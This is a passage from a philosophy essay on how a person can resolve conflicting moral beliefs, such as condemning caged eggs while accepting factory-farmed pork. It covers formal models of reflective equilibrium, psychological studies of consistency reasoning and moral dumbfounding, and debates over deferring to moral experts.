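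Freivogel also tested the complaint that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. On each of 30 structures, he tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments. Typically about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but they ended in only about 22 different sets of beliefs. In all 30 structures, every sentence in the pool appeared in at least one of these results, and so did its negation. But the results from a single starting set almost never included every sentence and its negation (8 runs out of 30,879). A person's own beliefs therefore restrict which sets of beliefs she can end up with, though often not to a single set.

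### Inconsistencies that survive

The results on consistency are less encouraging. Freivogel and Cacean ran the original model and three variants on 200 random structures of six to nine sentences, with 36 combinations of weights. When the starting commitments were inconsistent, only 46% of the original model's fixed points were consistent. Consistent commitments became inconsistent in about 4% of cases.

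The 46% is an average over very different settings. The model removed every inconsistency when account had a weight of 0.8 and the other two measures 0.1 each, but removed none with some other weights. With two settings close to the weights in the animal example, it removed 62% and 81% of inconsistencies. In a variant without the squares, the model always removes inconsistencies if account outweighs faithfulness and never does if faithfulness outweighs account.

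Freivogel and Cacean also found that 62% of the set-ups with squared measures had more than one global optimum. This figure is not directly comparable with Freivogel's 77% with a single result. Freivogel counted only the full equilibria that the procedure reached, at one setting of the weights, while he and Cacean counted every combination that tied for the highest score, at all 36 settings.

Following the procedure would also take far more patience than anyone has. Each time it revises the commitments in a pool of seven sentences, it compares 2,187 possible sets. One variant, which still used the squares, changed the person's view on at most one sentence at a time, as real people might. Only 33% of its fixed points were global optima, compared with 76% for the original. Someone who improves her beliefs one by one can easily reach a point where no single change helps, even though changing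 several at once would.

Freivogel's conference poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* also compares the model with a rule that involves hardly any reasoning. The rule leaves consistent beliefs alone and otherwise drops one at random. The model was better than the rule at removing inconsistencies with one set of weights and worse with another. It generally did well when account and systematicity had large weights. So whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative seems to depend on the weights.

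### One case at a time

In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, every sentence is available for consideration from the start. People more often meet cases one after another, so whoever presents the cases can also choose their order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model this process in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. In their model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule.

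Suppose someone's central case is YYYN, and her rule covers any case that differs from it in at most one of the four features. She then meets NYYY, which intuitively belongs under her rule but differs from the centre in two features. She can suppress the intuition, set the case aside for later, raise her tolerance or move the centre. Moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY would bring in the new case and keep the old one. But the first would also admit NNYN and the second YYNY, and neither would admit both. In one version of the model she picks between such options at random, and in another she changes the less important features first.

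Once she has classified a case, she never reconsiders it, and any later change to her rule must be consistent with that verdict. The cases she meets early therefore limit how she can classify later ones. Real people can reconsider, but the experiments with Switch and Push suggest that an early verdict can affect a later one.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built the model so that each simulated person would reach an equilibrium on their own, then tested whether ten of them would reach the same one. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding rules that accept everything or nothing. If all were equally likely, two people would agree by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulated people could share a starting rule, intuitions about cases, the order of the cases and habits for dealing with conflicts. Sharing more of these made agreement more likely, but people with a great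 deal in common could still diverge. The simulated people never talked to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities that agree do so partly because of discussion.

### Choosing the settings

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, on which people can be justified in holding different sets of beliefs, though not just any set. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it is less help to a person who has asked which of her beliefs to give up. If she would be equally justified in condemning the pork and in accepting the eggs, she cannot decide between them on grounds of justification, and whoever picks one has gone beyond what her beliefs support.

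Beisbart and colleagues consider three ways to set the weights. The method might require particular weights, the right weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose her own. Nobody has established which weights the method requires. Beisbart and colleagues suggest looking for weights that produce the most plausible results, but somebody has to judge which results are plausible, and much of the disagreement on a disputed moral question is about exactly that. Letting the person choose would be more respectful, but it's hard to see what, other than liking the results, could lead her to give systematicity a weight of 0.55 rather than 0.20.

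The same goes for the pool of sentences, the list of implications, the order of cases and the way of breaking ties. None of these is a moral opinion about hens or pigs, and the outsider who settles them may think of them as technical details. Sometimes they make no difference, and he has only worked out what her beliefs imply. In the tie between s1 and s2, however, one of them has to decide the result. If he tells her that her own beliefs lead to s2 but doesn't mention s1, she has little reason to weigh what looks like her own conclusion. If she then accepts it, he has arbitrated between s1 and s2, even though he used only beliefs she already held and may not have realised he was making a choice.

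## What people do when a conflict is pointed out

An outsider could avoid choosing weights and tie-breaking rules by pointing out a conflict and leaving the rest to the person. Suppose he tells someone that she can't be right both that there is nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food (s2) and that buying eggs from caged hens is wrong (s4). She could respond in at least five ways:

- She revises her judgment about the case and decides that caged eggs are all right after all.
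- She revises the principle and gives up s2.
- She finds a distinction, for instance between food that people need and food they merely like.
- She denies the facts and says that caged hens don't really suffer.
- She lives with the conflict.

Psychologists have seen people do most of these things, but they know much less about why a person does one rather than another.

### Consistency reasoning

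The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give the most detailed account of how noticing a conflict changes a person's mind, a process they call consistency reasoning. A person compares particular cases that she has judged differently, and revises one of her judgments if she finds no relevant difference between the cases. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) illustrates the steps with Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a new suit to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to feed a starving child far away.

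1. The person reacts quickly to each case. She feels that she must save the drowning child but need not pay to feed the starving one.
2. Thinking more slowly, she notices that the cases look alike although her reactions differ. She wonders whether distance explains this, and checks whether distance intuitively seems to matter.
3. If it doesn't, the mismatch makes her uncomfortable and she wants to remove it.
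4. She either revises whichever reaction seems less tenable or proposes another difference, such as that many other people could feed the starving child.
5. If she proposes a difference, she tests it on a new case. Singer adds bystanders who stand around the pond and do nothing. If she still thinks she must save the child, the new difference has failed too, and she starts again.

A person responding to a conflict compares a few cases. Unlike someone seeking reflective equilibrium, she need not state a principle, and she does not try to make all her beliefs fit together. She may revise an emotion or an inclination to act, as well as a belief.

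Campbell and Kumar's main example comes from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother decided they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would kill them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The idea of surrendering Marius repelled the family. They could see no relevant difference between him and Jan, so they decided to help Jan escape. The mother could have been just as consistent by answering that the Oslo family should surrender Marius, but she was much surer that they should not, so she changed her mind about Jan.

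### Whether it changes people's minds

In their 2022 book *A Better Ape*, Kumar and Campbell write that there is "plenty of evidence that people actually change their moral opinions" in this way. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, traced this evidence to three papers on how the order of trolley cases affects people's judgments about them. According to Kumar and Campbell, people who have just condemned Push also condemn Switch because they see no relevant difference between the two.

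None of the three papers was designed to study consistency reasoning, and psychologists have other explanations for their results. One is that people treat their first verdict as evidence and update their beliefs more in one direction than the other. Another is that the first story draws attention to a certain chain of causes and effects, which people then read into the second. The changes were also small. Reading Push first shifted ratings of Switch by about half a point on a seven-point scale in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, and by a full point in their 2015 experiment. Small changes could add up if people reasoned often and each change lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people over time to find out.

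Rehren and Blunden asked whether moral reasoning explains large historical changes, such as the decline of hostility to gay people. An outsider who points out one person's inconsistency needs only a much smaller change. If that person is almost equally sure of s2 and s4, a shift of half a point might be enough.

Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, still think consistency reasoning is the most likely explanation of the trolley results. They add that moral arguments usually work slowly and among people who trust one another. Their example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation known for picketing soldiers' funerals with anti-gay signs. She left in 2012, after people she had befriended on Twitter had spent years questioning her about inconsistencies in her views. She believes she needed their kindness in order to listen,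 but might never have changed her mind without their arguments. She may be right, though it is hard to know what would have happened without one or the other. If arguments do take years to work, a half-hour experiment is a poor way to test them.

*Fallible but improvable*, a newer study, tests the idea more directly. In its largest experiment, 1,313 participants rated all five pairs of matched scenarios twice. The researchers varied only how they presented the scenarios in the second round.

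| Second round | Mismatched pairs that came to match | Average fall in inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario at a time, as before | 38% | 23% |
| Both scenarios on one screen | 52% | 38% |
| Both on one screen, after participants saw their first answers and judged whether they were consistent | 51% | 48% |

The inconsistency score adds up the gaps between paired answers and ranges from 0 to 25. Seeing both scenarios together clearly lowered it. The prompt to check for consistency may have lowered it a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three groups, 30% of the mismatched pairs stayed unchanged and 7% moved further apart.

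Even people who only answered again became more consistent. Their average score fell from 5.1 to 3.7. Random changes would not explain this drop, because they should create about as many mismatches as they remove. By the second round these participants had seen every scenario, so they could make comparisons that were impossible at first. Most of the original mismatches were also fairly small. The scores imply an average gap of about 1.7 points on a six-point scale, so many people could become consistent without reversing a verdict.

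Participants who recognised their own inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some of them didn't change their answers, and others became more consistent without saying that anything was wrong. Pointing out a conflict may therefore add little to presenting the cases side by side. These results come from one short session, so they don't show whether the changes last, which is the question Rehren and Blunden raise.

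An outsider might still help someone who would never have compared the cases. Luptakova and colleagues investigated why people recognise inconsistencies more readily in others than in themselves. They thought people might be protecting their own views, but making them answerable to others for their judgments had no effect. People also spent longer checking other people's answers than their own, though this explained only a small part of the difference.

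### A case against a principle

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested what people do when a case contradicts a principle they accept. The principle was that in life-or-death situations, one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. The case was Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Most people endorse the principle, but almost everyone condemns the killing.

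In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged a series of stories, then used a slider to rate their agreement with several statements, including the principle. Nobody told them that anything conflicted. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. Among these 67, those who had read Transplant rated the principle 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group immediately after the stories, and 0.59 lower when they came back.

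A second experiment repeated the result and added groups who first saw the principle six hours after the stories. Readers of Transplant again agreed with it less. In these groups, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read Transplant would rate the principle higher than a randomly chosen Transplant reader about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This suggests that people had become less confident of the principle without being asked about it. The analysis covered 117 of the 373 people who started, since most didn't return.

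Here participants moved away from the principle and kept their verdict on the case. It is less clear that they changed their minds about morality. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they read "whatever means necessary". If Transplant made them notice that the words allow this, they may have realized they had never accepted the principle literally. The same could happen to someone who hears what s2 implies about caged hens.

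Horne and colleagues also suggest that a person who holds a principle firmly enough might deny that the case falls under it. They think this is especially likely when she has defended the principle in public, but they did not test it.

### Verdicts without reasons

In the standard example of moral dumbfounding, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in private, with contraception, and come to no harm. Many people call this wrong, give reasons that the story rules out, and end up saying it's "just wrong".

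A dumbfounded person isn't necessarily inconsistent, since she can believe both that something is wrong and that she can't explain why. But she may also be dumbfounded when an outsider asks what the difference is between caged eggs and factory-farmed pork. She may find no answer and still judge them differently, either because she sees a difference she can't put into words or because she doesn't want to give up pork.

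The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others took dumbfounding as evidence that moral judgments come from intuition and that reasons come afterwards. For almost two decades, this claim rested on a single unpublished study of 30 people. Royzman and colleagues later offered participants a list of possible reasons, such as that incest might cause harm or that it breaks a rule. Many people endorsed one, and when the researchers excluded them, hardly any dumbfounded participants remained. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, reply that people may endorse a reason on a list without having based their judgment on it. They estimate that the earlier exclusions had an error rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% for their own stricter rule. Some participants were still dumbfounded under the stricter rule.

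McHugh and colleagues also ran the research outside Western countries, with 165 students in China, a sample in India, and a third sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants judged stories that included incest and eating flesh from a corpse. After reading counterarguments, they could answer that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they had a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Some people in each sample gave the last answer, the only one counted as dumbfounded. In their account, McHugh and colleagues say that people learn to classify acts, so someone who has always heard a taboo act treated as wrong, and has never discussed it, will call it wrong automatically.

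Their measure shows whether people can state a reason, which is different from whether they have one. Kumar and May suggest that people who condemn the siblings may sense that incest is risky even when it does no harm. Others may have given a good answer when they said that incest is wrong, and failed only to explain why incest in general is wrong, which philosophers also find difficult. Being unable to defend a verdict is also weak evidence against it. Huckleberry Finn, for example, was right to protect Jim even though he could give no reason for doing so.

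### Doubting the facts

Meat-eaters can avoid a conflict with their concern for animals by deciding that the animals they eat have little mental life. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated an Australian experiment, this time with 959 American meat-eaters. Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb. A caption said that one would go to another paddock to graze, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. Participants then rated each animal's mental capacities, such as pain, pleasure and planning. On average, they credited an animal with less of a mind if it was going to be food. The effect was modest, at 0.30 standard deviations, but the caption gave no information about what the animal could feel.

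People treat an animal's mind as relevant when their own meals are not in question. Faunalytics' *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* describes an experiment about "trablans", an imaginary alien species. Of the people who read that trablans used tools, 93% disapproved of a proposal to eat them, compared with 60% of those who read a description that made them seem unintelligent. In a doctoral thesis, Riley (2021) had people read that pigs are more intelligent than dogs. This led them to judge eating pork more wrong when they imagined other people's point of view, but not when they answered from their own. People might therefore consider an outsider's question more fairly if it is about a species they have never eaten.

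### Changes that last

In experiments published in 1971, the psychologist Milton Rokeach confronted students at Michigan State University with what he took to be a conflict in their values. The students first ranked 18 values by importance. Rokeach then showed some of them that students at the university had, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and commented that they seemed to care more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them how views on civil rights correlated with the ranking of equality. More than a year later, these students still ranked equality higher than the control group did. They were also more likely to respond to a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

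Other researchers tried the method with other values, and Rokeach and his colleagues built a television programme around it. In a 1994 review, Grube, Mayton and Ball-Rokeach judged the method effective but found the evidence on why it works ambiguous. Rokeach thought that people changed because they were dissatisfied with themselves. He had given them cause to be by accusing them of selfishness in his comment. Students could have removed the conflict by caring less about civil rights, but few would have wanted to after that accusation.

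Ethics teaching can also affect what people do. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021) summarises a study he ran with Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer of more than a thousand students at the University of California, Riverside. Some students studied the ethics of factory farming through an article, a 50-minute discussion and an optional video, and the rest studied charitable giving. Using receipts from campus restaurants, the researchers found that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25% among students who had studied factory farming. In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), they again found a reduction after 730 students had read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Rachels starts from a principle that most students probably accept, that it is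 wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason.

The lessons also included facts about farms and an hour with classmates, so we can't attribute the whole effect to students noticing a conflict. Teaching also doesn't always change behavior. *Interventions and Animal Consumption* reports a laboratory study and a classroom study in which lessons about animals made students less inclined to justify eating meat but had no measurable effect on how much of it they said they ate. The Riverside researchers had more than 13,000 receipts, so they could detect an effect that a questionnaire would probably miss.

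### Breaking a rule about gambles

Economists and psychologists have done similar experiments on choices between gambles, where the conflict is easier to state exactly. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets, and choosing first between A and B, then between C and D.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
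| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A and D, which violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, outcomes that are the same whichever option one takes should not affect the choice. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. The statistician Leonard Savage defended the axiom but broke it himself when he first saw gambles like these. After setting them out in a table, he decided that preferring D had been a mistake.

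Other people are less willing to be corrected. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students who had made such choices one argument for the axiom and one against it. Most of those who had broken the axiom did so again. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more willingness to revise in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow, with money at stake, and then had them choose between gambles. People who broke a rule they had picked could change their choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many changed their choices to follow the rule. The two results are compatible, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed the rule, while Slovic and Tversky's had been given an argument for rejecting it.

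The independence axiom specifies which differences between the gambles are irrelevant, but people disagree about which differences between caged eggs and factory-farmed pork are irrelevant. Preferences between gambles also aren't true or false, as moral beliefs seem to be. A person who changes her choice from D to C has lost nothing if she is content with it, but a person who drops s4 for consistency may have dropped a true belief, and hens may suffer as a result. In both kinds of conflict, consistency doesn't determine what to change. The axiom permits both A with C and B with D, so the person choosing between gambles could change either choice.

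### Steering the outcome

In several of these examples, people kept the judgment they held more firmly. Marius's mother was surer about her son than about Jan, and almost everyone is sure about Transplant. Firmness may determine which judgment people give up, but these examples don't test this properly because nobody varied how firm the judgments were. There is better evidence that people resolve more conflicts when they see both cases together. The evidence also suggests that having something to lose, such as pork, makes people less willing to apply a consideration to themselves.

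If people usually keep the firmer judgment, whoever chooses the comparison can often predict the result. Marius compared Jan with himself, and his mother could hardly have answered that a family should surrender her own son. A frightened neighbour could instead have asked her what she would want her sister to do if a stranger collapsed at the sister's door and hiding him might get the children killed. She might well have wanted her sister to turn him away, and the same reasoning would have led her to surrender Jan. Neither question contains a false statement, and both rest on a real similarity.

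The order of the questions can have a similar effect. The essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent* gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks Carol how long a homeless person should spend in prison for stealing $10,000 from a middle-class family. She says five years. She then has to sentence a rich banker who stole $10 million. Her first thought is about ten years, but she feels bound by her earlier answer and says life. If she had sentenced the banker first and said ten years, a strictly proportional sentence for the homeless person would have been less than four days. An outsider who stopped after these two questions would find Carol consistent in either order, but would reach very different conclusions about her views on theft.

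The outsider also has to decide which conflicts to mention, since most people have too many to discuss. A vegetarian friend will probably bring up the pork before the tax return. The outsider can reduce his influence by presenting the cases together, asking what differences the other person sees before giving his own view, and looking for a comparison that favours the belief he would like them to drop. With the mother, that would mean asking about both Marius and her sister, which would give her a fairer view of the question but might make it harder for her to decide before the Nazis arrived.

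## Whether to defer to someone else's moral judgment

Some people who find their moral beliefs in conflict would rather have an answer than more questions. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Someone torn between the taste of a steak and the suffering of the animal could type in the question and believe whatever came back. Many people who are comfortable following a map app would feel uneasy about this, and philosophers disagree about whether that unease is justified.

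Moral deference is believing a moral claim because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. Howell adds that whether a person is deferring depends on why they still hold the belief, not on what first prompted it. If a friend tells a woman that it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens and she comes to see why, she is no longer deferring. She could also stop buying the eggs because he said it was wrong, without forming any belief herself, which Howell calls deferring in action.

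### What an outsider could know better

Howell is least troubled by deference about facts. Someone might accept that eating meat is wrong because a friend knows more about what animals feel. In other cases the outsider applies values the person already has. Howell's example is a man who asks his priest whether to lie when his parents ask if they were good parents. The man believes that he shouldn't lie and that he should honour his parents, and the priest acts as "a sort of moral calculator". Howell is most troubled by people who take a new basic value from someone else.

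By stipulation, the person who accepts both s2 (there is nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food) and s4 (buying eggs from caged hens is wrong) already has the facts. An outsider may notice sooner that the two beliefs conflict, but once he has shown her, she can check the logic herself. A calculator like the priest's seems to suit her because it would use only her own values, but those values support more than one answer, as the ties in the formal models showed. She still doesn't know which belief is true, or perhaps which one she is more deeply committed to. Whether those are different things depends on what moral truth is.

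### What moral truth might be

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks or wants. At least one of s2 and s4 then misdescribes the moral facts, and an outsider might know which, even if everything she cares about supports the other answer. But if some people can know more about morality than others, it is puzzling that deferring to them seems odd, when people readily take a geographer's word for where Tartu is. The philosopher Sarah McGrath raised this puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011).

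Constructivists think that moral truth depends on the standpoint of the people who make moral judgments. On Sharon Street's version, a claim about what a person has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own values together with the non-moral facts. An outsider can then know better than the person only about what follows from those values. When two of the person's values conflict, Street holds that the deeper one prevails, where depth depends on how strongly the person holds a value and how central it is to everything else they value. So an old friend could correct someone about eggs by pointing out that she has cared about animals all her life and has never given s2 much thought. If her two beliefs went equally deep, there would be no right answer for the friend to know. Street also accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything would have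 most reason to torture, so no one could correct him either.

Other constructivist views are more compatible with deferring to outsiders. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, McGrath replies that if a procedure like this has correct answers, some people will be better at carrying it out than others, just as some are better at mathematics. Deferring to them would then make as much sense as it would under realism.

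Cultural relativists hold that moral claims are true or false according to the code a society accepts. On this view, someone who accepts both s2 and s4 is wrong about the code, unless the code itself is inconsistent, and an anthropologist or a well-informed neighbour could best correct her. The view also implies that Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would have been correcting him if they had told him to hand over Jim, which is a good reason to reject it. A cruder relativism, on which whatever a person accepts is true for her, can't easily explain what is wrong with accepting both s2 and s4.

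Expressivists hold that a judgment that something is wrong expresses an attitude, such as a plan not to do it, and does not begin as a description of anything. On this view, the conflict between s2 and s4 is a conflict of attitudes, since she both rules out buying the eggs and allows it. She could satisfy both attitudes by not buying any, so expressivists have to explain why holding both is inconsistent, which is a well-known difficulty for them. Correcting her would mean bringing her to attitudes that fit together and that she would stand by if she knew more. Expressivism is compatible with relying on other people. The expressivist Allan Gibbard holds that, under the right conditions, the fact that someone else independently finds a norm credible counts in favour of accepting it oneself.

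McGrath doubts that any of these theories explains why deference seems odd. People who argue about abortion act as if there were a right answer, unlike fans cheering for the Yankees, so their unease about deference can't come from a belief that there isn't one. She is probably right about the unease, but the theories still matter to someone choosing whom to ask. Realists should ask whoever judges questions about animals best, while followers of Street should ask whoever knows them best.

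### The ideal observer

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine each one vividly, is consistent, and has no personal interests at stake or special feelings for particular people. It is otherwise like a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge because it would have made the definition circular.

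An ideal observer would know exactly what each hen goes through and how much people enjoy each omelette, and would never accept both s2 and s4. But two ideal observers might not reach the same verdict, as Richard Brandt objected soon afterwards. Nothing on Firth's list determines how much a hen's suffering counts against a person's pleasure, and two normal people might weigh them differently.

Firth's theory is more useful here as a list of ways one real judge can be better placed than another. A friend who has worked on an egg farm, can picture what he saw there and has no money in the business is closer to Firth's ideal observer than someone who has only seen an egg carton.

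### What a person misses by deferring

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives the best-known explanation of why deference falls short. She grants that someone who takes a reliable friend's word may come to know that eating meat is wrong, but says they do not gain moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give their own. They can work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and can supply the reasons if they know only that it is wrong. They can also do both for similar cases. Like swimming, these abilities take practice, so hearing the right answer is not enough to acquire them.

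Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases. It also lets them do the right thing for the right reason. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because somebody told him to, he does what is right, but he is not responding to what makes it right.

Suppose the friend says that s2 is false and the woman believes him. Her beliefs about eggs are now consistent. But if she doesn't know what was wrong with s2, she won't know what to think about boiling lobsters alive, and will have to ask him again. Still, she understands more than someone who had no opinion before deferring, because she already believed s4 and can explain it by describing how the hens live. She takes on trust only that whatever drew her to s2 does not outweigh the hens' living conditions. Hills's objection therefore applies less to her belief in s4 than to her reason for dropping s2.

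A friend can also give more than a verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative, as distinct from plain deference. If he talked her through lobsters and leather as well as eggs, she might rely less on his judgment next time.

Howell thinks the problem with deferring has to do with character. A virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, but someone who believes she ought to give to the needy only because she was told so may feel no inclination to give. Hills replies that the feelings may follow later, so trusting a reliable person could be a first step towards virtue. Howell's worry is more serious for someone trying to become consistent. If she accepts a belief on trust and doesn't connect it with her other beliefs, it may contradict some of them without her noticing.

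Neither philosopher concludes that people should never defer. Hills compares the decision to defer with the decision to drink. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can never stop at one should not try to copy her. Similarly, some people should practise making their own moral judgments, while others would do better to follow a wiser person's instructions.

### Ordinary moral advice

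*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people rely on one another's moral judgment all the time and that nothing is wrong with it. For example, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more, and a schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. The couple and the girl each ask a friend and believe the answer.

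They have good reasons to defer. The couple want the money and the girl likes her friends, so they may suspect that their own judgment is biased. Even if they know about a bias, they may not know how large it is, and they may overcorrect for it. If they think further after hearing the advice, they could talk themselves out of it. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, a skill Sliwa compares to reading X-rays. Karen Jones (1999) describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. She thinks he should have believed the women he knew when they called someone sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

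Hills distinguishes taking advice, which a person examines critically, from simply believing what someone says. Sliwa finds no sharp line between them. Someone who trusts another person may still need to question what they say, as a patient should if her doctor prescribes a spoonful of cyanide, and people often ask for advice because they want to stop deliberating. The couple could treat their friend as an adviser or as something closer to an arbitrator, and an onlooker might not be able to tell which.

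But the couple already care about fairness and need help applying it, whereas the woman with s2 and s4 has to choose between two moral beliefs. Sliwa discusses a case much closer to hers. Eleanor, who enjoys meat, asks a reliable friend whether eating it is wrong, and believes him when he says yes. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor has made a mistake. Thoughtful people disagree about meat, so if she had asked another equally sensible friend, she might have ended up believing the opposite. Similarly, someone who owns a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one of the experts who disagree about it. So even a philosopher who sees nothing special about moral testimony would probably deny that the woman could settle the question of eggs by asking one friend.

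*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) gives a moral argument for deferring: people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and sometimes they can do that by following someone who judges better. *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* (Fritz) retells Enoch's main example. Emotion easily sways Enoch's judgment about whether a military action is permissible. A colleague judges more carefully, and Enoch has often come round to the colleague's view. If Enoch trusted his own judgment about the next war and was wrong, other people would suffer for it.

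Enoch's argument is most persuasive when every option might wrong somebody, as when someone is deciding whether to support a war. The woman in the shop, like the canteen manager, can avoid the risk by not buying the eggs. She would need a good judge more if her neighbour were hungry and eggs were the only food she could get.

### Finding a moral expert

In a 1972 paper, Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have some claim to be moral experts. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) summarise his view in *Artificial moral experts*, saying that such experts know moral theories and concepts, argue well, find out the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath objects that students who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet such criteria. Professors who far exceed these criteria disagree with one another about all sorts of moral questions, so meeting the criteria can't make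 a person reliable. The experiments on the order of trolley cases support the same conclusion. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* counters that if philosophers understand moral problems better, they should also judge them better, other things being equal. That may be so, but a philosopher with strong intuitions may use her understanding mainly to defend them.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda think disagreement among philosophers is overrated, because different theories often lead to the same conclusion. They suggest consulting more than one expert when experts do disagree, as people do with doctors. This works well for a question such as whether it is wrong to hurt animals for no reason, but it is less useful when a second opinion is likely to contradict the first.

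McGrath's deeper worry is that nobody can check a moral expert's record independently. A person can test a forecast by going outside even if she knows nothing about meteorology, can tell whether a cobbler's shoes last, and can see who gets lost even if her own sense of direction is poor. But she has to use her own moral judgment to tell whether Singer or Korsgaard is right about animals. McGrath (2023), summarizing her book *Moral Knowledge*, says that the people we credit with an unusually good sense of right and wrong tend to be those who agree with us. So someone with poor moral judgment will probably choose an expert who shares her mistakes.

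Howell thinks the difficulty of checking a moral expert's record is less unusual than it seems. Most people can't check a leading physicist's record either, so they rely on what others say about it. If people had to establish that a source was reliable before trusting it, they would need another source for that, and so on without end. This is a fair defense of trusting a stranger's directions, but it helps less when a person already knows that the possible moral experts contradict each other.

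Rodríguez-López and Rueda mention another suggestion, which is to look at how people have fared after following an expert's advice. This might reveal a good deal when the advice is about quarrels or marriage, but it could mislead badly when the advice is about eggs, because someone who follows bad advice may eat well and sleep soundly while the hens suffer.

### Disagreeing with oneself

A person with inconsistent moral beliefs may have a special reason to look to someone else's judgment, because she has reached two conflicting answers to the same question. She is in much the same position as someone whose moral judgments are unstable, whom Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare to two people who disagree. They think disagreeing with oneself is at least as worrying as disagreeing with someone else, because a person can't dismiss either of her own answers as coming from a less competent judge.

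A simple calculation shows why this could make deference easier to justify. Suppose a friend has a probability r of judging caged eggs correctly, whichever answer is correct. Let q be the probability she gives to s4 before asking him. If he tells her that s4 is true, and his opinion is independent of the evidence she has already used, the new probability is:

qr / (qr + (1 − q)(1 − r))

This is more than a half whenever q + r is more than 1. If she is evenly divided, so that q is 0.5, any friend who does better than chance can raise s4 above a half, and one who is right 60% of the time raises it to 60%. If she had been 80% sure that the eggs were fine, the same friend would raise s4 only from 20% to 27%, and she should go on thinking they are fine. Because she is conflicted, she can reasonably be moved by someone who is far from a moral expert.

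However, she has learned little, because the probability is only 60%. That might be enough for choosing an egg supplier, but it is a poor reason to stop thinking about hens. The calculation also treats the friend as an adviser, because it combines his opinion with hers. In Joseph Raz's theory, an authority's directives replace a person's own weighing of reasons, and the calculation gives no reason for the friend's opinion to do that.

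Philosophers who write about disagreement between peers are similarly cautious. Fritz distinguishes becoming less confident, suspending judgment, and switching to the other person's view. Only switching is deference. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, even the philosophers who ask people to concede most to a peer recommend only meeting in the middle or suspending judgment. Her conflict alone is therefore a reason to be less sure of s2 and s4, but to adopt someone else's answer, she also needs a reason to think he is likely to be right.

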